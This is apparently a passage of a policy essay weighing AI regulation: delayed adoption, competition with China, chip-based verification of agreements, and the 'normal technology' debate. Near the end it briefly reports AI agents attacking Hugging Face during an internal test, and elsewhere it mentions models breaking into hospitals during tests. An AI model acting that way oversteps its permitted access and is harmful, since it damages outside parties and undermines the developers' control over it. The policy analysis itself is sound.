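In Jones's simplest model, waiting cannot make AI safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), examines a case in which it can. In their model, a new technology spreads through different sectors and may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, but a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up as the evidence improves.

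Uncertainty and irreversible harm favour delay. Suppose a new system would bring $100 billion in benefits if safe, but has a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a permanent $300 billion loss. Adopting it everywhere now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $20 billion on average, which is better than never adopting it. If instead a year's trial would reveal any flaw, and the delay would reduce the benefits of a safe system to $95 billion, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95, or $76 billion on average.

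The trial doesn't need to be very accurate. In this example, waiting is better as long as the trial has more than about a 7 percent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If nobody would learn anything from the trial, waiting would be worth only $16 billion, and the critics would be right to call the delay a waste.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This weakens the argument that AI is too valuable to delay, since the same abilities may make it both valuable and dangerous. In their model, companies that don't pay for all the damage adopt the technology too quickly. A single tax on every sector helps but generally isn't enough, because the danger differs between sectors. For example, a government might allow AI in advertising years before allowing it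 to run a power grid.

Their model is about where people use a technology, so it supports limits on use more directly than limits on training. It supports slower training only if training itself can cause permanent harm, or if releasing an AI model is hard to reverse. The important evidence is how much developers and governments learn from a delay. Anthropic's postponement of its next model until January could provide a little of that evidence, if the company reports which problems it found and fixed in the extra time.

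### If China keeps going

A country gains little from restricting a dangerous model if the same model appears elsewhere a few months later. Kahn reports Sacks's argument that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. The danger would remain, and the leading country might share fewer of its safety findings or use its lead against others.

American laboratories appear to have only a short lead over Chinese developers. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed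 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest score for an open model. The gap of about 12 points doesn't translate directly into months.

How a national rule affects this lead depends on how the follower makes progress. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and makes its developers wait 75 days after each generation of models. If Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones would have without the rule, the lead disappears during the fourth generation. But developers can also copy the leader, by training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (distillation) or by reading its published research. If most of China's progress comes from copying, a pause in America would slow both countries.

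In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus replies that China is closing the gap for reasons other than American regulation. The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, which supports his point and shows that a lack of rules doesn't guarantee a lead, although strict rules could still shrink it. Kahn adds that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those laws cover a different danger, so they are only weak evidence that China would accept limits on frontier models.

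A rule can also push customers toward foreign models. After the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, the British government began to assess the harm of losing American models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises. A customer with the same worry might choose an open Chinese model, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. *Asserting American leadership in open source AI*, published by Horowitz's firm a16z, says that 80 percent of developers building with open-source tools already use Chinese ones. The firm has an interest in this debate, and the figure covers only developers who use open tools.

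Limits on physical equipment may also move AI development elsewhere. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Holly Buck as arguing that a ban on new data centres would change where companies develop AI and who can use it, but wouldn't stop its development. Aaron Regunberg replies that such a ban is a way to force companies to accept democratic control, so its supporters don't need it to last. Miller similarly complains that American controls on chip exports led China to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry. But until China's chips are as good and as plentiful as American ones, the controls may preserve part of the lead that a slowdown would use up.

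### What an agreement would have to check

An agreement with China would answer much of the objection, since a common rule would leave neither country at a disadvantage. In September the two governments agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to a dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that their next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what a developer may build. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, whereas Marcus wants the United States at least to consider working with China.

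Each side would need a way to catch the other cheating. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock.

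Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a country declared a million chips and used 100,000 of them in a forbidden training run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those chips about 96 percent of the time. But the sample would miss them if the country hid all 100,000 from the inspectors. Chips sold before an agreement would also lack the new features, and better methods might allow a dangerous run on fewer chips than the rules assumed.

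Amodei's waiting period would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs because it restricts what a developer does with a finished model. An inspector might struggle to tell whether the model is writing code for its successor or for a customer. Governments could start with things they can count, such as chips and large data centres, and learn whether inspections work before either side relies on them for its security.

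A national rule may still be useful in the meantime. A rule that prevents models from breaking into hospitals during tests removes some of the danger even if other countries have no such rule. The foreign-rival objection is strongest against limits on the speed of development and weakest against easy precautions such as sealing a test environment. Researchers could test how well the objection applies to such limits by checking whether Chinese progress slows when American companies hold back new models. If the gap stays about the same size, Chinese companies probably depend on American ones.

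### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether frontier developers are the right target. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories had electric motors long before their productivity rose much, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. In their view, a new ability in a laboratory matters only after companies have turned it into products and people have learned to use them.

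Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in dangerous settings. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After such failures, hospitals and their regulators demand more evidence. Harm then appears in particular places, usually in time for someone to respond, and is more like the bookkeeping error in the earlier comparison than the epidemic.

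Opponents of regulation also doubt that a developer alone can make a model safe, because safety depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender will use it for marketing or to steal passwords. The email provider can see who sent the email, how many people received it and where its links lead, so it is better able to stop the theft.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the collective action argument. They agree that companies can race to the bottom on safety when other people suffer the harm, and cite steamboats, mines and meatpacking as examples. Regulation ended or reduced those races by making companies pay for safety, and they expect the same in AI. But they would leave most of the regulation to each sector's own regulators, such as those that already supervise medicine and cars.

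For disasters, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Banks can fix weak software, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous virus. These defences work against old models, foreign models and criminals who use no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since one flaw could affect everyone who relied on the same model. In 2024 they also wrote that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Jones's results show that conclusions can depend heavily on such an estimate.

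### Replies and later writing

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading quickly because professionals could start using chatbots without waiting for institutional approval. AI companies face even fewer obstacles. A developer can use its latest model to build the next one within weeks, while a hospital may take ten years to trust a new tool. Freedom Bunker repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems.

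In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean harmless or unimportant. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would not be normal if such systems arrived and spread soon. They also expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, so rapid progress on tests since then doesn't refute either side.

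The joint article called for transparency, auditing and reporting, and for governments that understand what AI companies are doing. Both sides thought a secret, rapid burst of AI development inside a company would be bad and governments should watch for it. A sector regulator could not watch for it, because a company that uses AI to improve AI need not sell anything to a hospital or a bank. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about limits on development, and much less about whether officials should be able to see it.

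The 2026 break-ins challenge the view that harm arises in use, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have prevented the attack, and that Hugging Face detected the intruder and recovered. On their view, there is a strong case for isolating tests better, but it doesn't justify slowing the whole industry.

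Resilience also has a collective action problem. Suppose a developer could block a kind of attack for $20 million, while 10,000 hospitals and banks could defend themselves for $50,000 each, or $500 million in total. The developer would pay none of that $500 million. If attackers could switch to an open model, the money might still be well spent. But if the attack required one of the newest models, it would be much cheaper to make their few developers act, at least until other models became capable enough.

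The value of a rule on frontier developers depends partly on how long a dangerous ability stays limited to their models. Evaluators could measure this by recording when a frontier model first performs a dangerous task and when a freely available model can do the same. A two-year gap would give hospitals time to prepare while a common rule held the danger back, but if the gap were only two months, most of the money would be better spent on preparing the hospitals.
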